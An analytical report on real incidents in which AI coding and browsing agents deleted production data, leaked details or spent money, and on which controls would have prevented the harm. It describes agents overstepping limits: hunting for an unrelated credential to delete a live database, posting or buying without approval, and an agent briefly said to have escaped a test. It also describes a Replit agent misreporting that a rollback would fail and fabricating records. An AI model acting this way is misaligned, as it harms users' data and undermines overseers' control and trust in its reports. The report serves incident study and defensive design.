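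*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026) presented a second Cyera count twelve days after the first. It found 219 relevant cases in a random sample of 500, or 44%, compared with 4.7% of the records in the first count. Data leaks made up 24% of the cases, compared with 10% in the first. The second count evidently used a broader definition, since its examples include a laboratory test by Apollo Research that harmed no live system. Both counts are useful for finding cases to investigate, but neither can be used to estimate how often agents cause damage.

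### Why did the number of cases jump?

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December. They link it to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, which is plausible. The number of public cases depends on three things:

public cases = tasks given to agents × share that go badly wrong × share of those that someone reports.

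If companies gave agents three times as many tasks and people became twice as likely to report a failure, the number of documented cases would rise sixfold without agents becoming any less reliable. People probably did become more likely to report failures, because stories about runaway agents now attract a large audience, and a user who reads one may recognise a similar problem and post about it.

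The share of tasks that go wrong may have risen too, because people now give agents longer jobs and more access to live systems. To separate the three factors, Cyera would need monthly counts of the tasks agents carried out and an estimate of how many failures stay private. Even if only use has grown, more companies are suffering damage than before.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

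1. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. The agent searched for another credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, telling it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database.
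4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The token could do far more than manage domains. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that it had access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest of the four levels Railway offers. Railway admits that its set-up process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Crane disputes that there was a choice and writes that every token was in effect all-powerful.

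To guard against accidental deletion, Railway kept volumes recoverable for 48 hours if they were deleted through its dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The request log is better evidence than this reply, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The agent also quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction was about Git, though it could easily be read as covering a database.

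PocketOS got all its data back from separate backups that Railway keeps at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. The damage was therefore limited to a 30-hour crisis and a lot of emergency work.

Some incident records don't reflect the recovery. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery.

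### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, Financial Times) describes a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the interruption told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

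According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't ask for it.

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role had the wrong permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

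The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the employees describe how the agent came to attempt it. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, but it says it now requires peer review for production access, so the missing second approval seems to have mattered.

The parties also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Employees told the newspaper that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon replied at the time that "both instances" were user error and that the second hadn't affected a customer-facing cloud service. It later called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. These statements are consistent if the second failure affected only an internal system. Halamish and Tokarev describe two AWS disruptions without mentioning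 the dispute.

Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer user error as the explanation. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is sceptical of its rebuttals. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a separate series of incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. This is a reason not to rely solely on Amazon's account of the Kiro outage, though it doesn't show that the account is wrong. The employees who spoke to the newspaper may also have had their own motives, as some disliked Amazon's push to make developers use AI.

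### Replit, July 2025

Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs software for its users, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. The agent's ordinary access for building the software apparently extended to the live data, so it doesn't seem to have needed a stolen or forgotten credential. The code freeze was only an instruction to the model and did not block deletions in the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

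Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also wrongly told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin confirmed that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

Eisner adds that the agent made up thousands of records, apparently to hide the deletion. The fake records are a separate harm because someone could mistake them for records of real customers. It is much harder to establish whether the agent made them to hide the deletion.

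Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Here too, incident records overstate the loss. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", and Eisner refers to "complete data loss".

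### Meta, March 2026

An agent can also expose data that its own account cannot open. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) summarises a report by The Information. A Meta employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the employee's confirmation. The colleague followed the advice, which gave engineers unauthorised access to internal data about employees and users for almost two hours.

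Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though there was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. An employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed.

The only permission the agent is known to have used was permission to post on a forum, which few security teams would consider dangerous. A colleague with much greater access then made a change that opened the data to the wrong people. Nobody confirmed the agent's post before it went up, and no check blocked the colleague's change.

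The agent exceeded its limits by posting without the employee's approval, and the colleague then chose to act on its bad advice. Amazon's retail business had a similar case, but without an unapproved post. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Even a complete list of an agent's permissions won't include what people do because they trust its answers.

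### Cases outside software work

Cases from other kinds of work are less well documented. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) collects three:

- **A leaked bid.** A startup's browser agent sent out confidential details of a merger negotiation, including the name of a rival bidder and the price offered. It then sent an apology on its own. It had legitimate access to both the documents and the email account, and nobody reviewed the message first. The story comes from Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho, so it is an anecdote about another company.
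- **A box of eggs.** A Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery. The agent bought some, for $31.43, skipping the confirmation step that should have come before a purchase.
- **An emptied wallet.** Someone asked an autonomous trading agent for a few dollars' worth of tokens. It sent its entire holdings, worth roughly $250,000. There was no approval step and no way to reverse the transfer.

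*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a November 2026 case in which William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude the routine task of renumbering pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't delete.

A more famous case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show The Challenge. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* repeated the claim, which came from unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's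 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

The first reports said an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a Swedish reality TV series. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated that claim as disputed, and Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026), in the trade magazine TVBEurope, rejected it. A catalogue based only on the first reports would count one more agent deletion than the evidence supports. In both versions, the edited season was lost. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, and the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

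### How did the agents get their access?

| Case | Access the agent used | Missing check | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token found in an unrelated file | Confirmation or delay before deletion | About 30 hours of disruption |
| Amazon's Kiro | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Second person's approval | 13-hour interruption |
| Replit | Development access that reached live data | Separation of live data | None known, after recovery |
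| Meta | Permission to post on a forum | Approval of the post; control on the later change | Data exposed for almost two hours |
| Merger email | Documents and an email account | Review before sending | Bid details disclosed |
| Operator | A shopping account | Confirmation before buying | $31.43 |
| Trading agent | Its own wallet | Approval or a cap on transfers | About $250,000 |
| Professor's notes | The professor's files | Approval before deletion | None known, after recovery |

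In seven of the eight cases, the agent seems to have used access that someone had given it or that came with the product. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a genuine token that Crane had created himself, but nobody had given it to the agent for its task. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials when they escaped an internal test in July 2026, according to Cyera, but that wasn't a customer deployment.

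Not all of the "validly granted" permissions were granted deliberately, though. The professor had to let Claude change his files so it could renumber pages. Amazon didn't mean to give its engineer such broad permissions, and Replit's users probably never made a decision about live data.

These eight cases are also the ones that someone described in enough detail to compare, so the seven-out-of-eight share can't be used to estimate the share among incidents in general. Cyera's catalogue doesn't provide an estimate either, because its 59 access-control cases combine agents that took a developer's higher privileges with agents that never had any limits to exceed.

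### Which controls would have prevented the harm?

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage. The Replit agent couldn't have deleted the live database without access to it, and Amazon says its engineer's role was too broad. A limit of $20 per transfer, for example, would have saved nearly all of the trading agent's money.

In the PocketOS case, the missing delay on deletions probably mattered more than the token's broad permissions. A token that could only manage domains would have been harmless, but the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict access to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to one kind of action. If Crane needed the token for the live system's domains, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete its database. Railway's fourth option, OAuth, allows more detailed permissions, but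 Railway designed it for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

Narrow permissions help less when the task requires the dangerous permission. An agent that handles email has to be able to send it, and an agent that edits lecture notes can ruin them without deleting a file.

**An approval step** could have stopped the harm in all eight cases, if the person had read the request and understood it. It is far from certain that someone at PocketOS would have done so, because the deletion was a line of code that contained a volume's identification number but nothing to show that the volume held live data. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though the danger was clear. A request to send $250,000 to a stranger or delete this year's lecture notes would have been much easier to judge than the one at PocketOS.

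Operator skipped its confirmation step. If the shop had required the customer to confirm each payment in a separate app, Operator couldn't have skipped that confirmation.

**Separate backups** saved PocketOS's database and the professor's notes, while Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback on Replit itself. Permanent loss may therefore be rarer than readers would expect from headlines about destroyed databases, although companies that never recovered their data may have been less willing to discuss it. Backups can't prevent an outage like the one PocketOS's customers experienced, or undo a leaked bid or a completed payment. To avoid these harms, a company has to stop the agent's action before it happens.

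### Configuration errors or the agent's choice?

Amazon says the Kiro outage was an ordinary access-control failure that happened to involve an AI tool. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, makes a similar argument about PocketOS and criticises Crane for storing such a powerful token. Security teams warned against unprotected tokens and untested backups long before AI agents existed.

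This view is right about what made the damage possible. It also identifies something a company can fix today, whereas it can't retrain the model it rents. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the providers responded by changing their own systems rather than relying on better instructions to the agent. Crane reached the same conclusion, arguing that a system prompt only advises a model and that enforcement has to happen in the systems the model calls.

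The configuration alone doesn't explain why the damage happened when it did. Crane's token would have been just as powerful if only a domain-management script had used it, but the script would only have added and removed domains, because nobody had programmed it to do anything else. The agent met an obstacle, looked for another credential and deleted a volume that it had no instructions to delete. As Abdelwahab writes for Railway, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Some models behaved similarly in experiments by Yang, Bu and colleagues, turning to more powerful tools after the ordinary ones failed.

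If agents carried out a million tasks, attempted an unrequested destructive action in one of every 100,000, and met no effective barrier in half of those attempts, there would be five damaging incidents. Halving either the number of bad attempts or the number of missing barriers would roughly halve the number of incidents. An ordinary script is very unlikely to delete something unplanned unless it has a bug, so a company using scripts could keep loose permissions for much longer without an incident.

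The configuration view also fits some cases better than others. It fits the Kiro outage fairly well, since Amazon already had a rule about second approvals and the engineers didn't follow it. It hardly fits the egg purchase, because Operator had a suitable confirmation step and the main cause was the agent making a purchase when the user had asked only for a price. PocketOS is in between, but the agent searched through unrelated files, which makes it hard to call the deletion an ordinary mistake with a token.

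Several cases involved both a confusing set-up and a bad decision. Cross describes a September 2026 incident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. The folder structure contained a Windows directory junction, which looks like a normal folder but leads to a different one, and the agent misread where the test copy ended. A person could have made the same mistake, but probably wouldn't have deleted so many files so quickly.

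Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but individual incidents aren't enough to make it. A company would have to give agents and engineers similar tasks with the same permissions, then count how often each attempted a destructive action that nobody had asked for, including attempts that its controls blocked.
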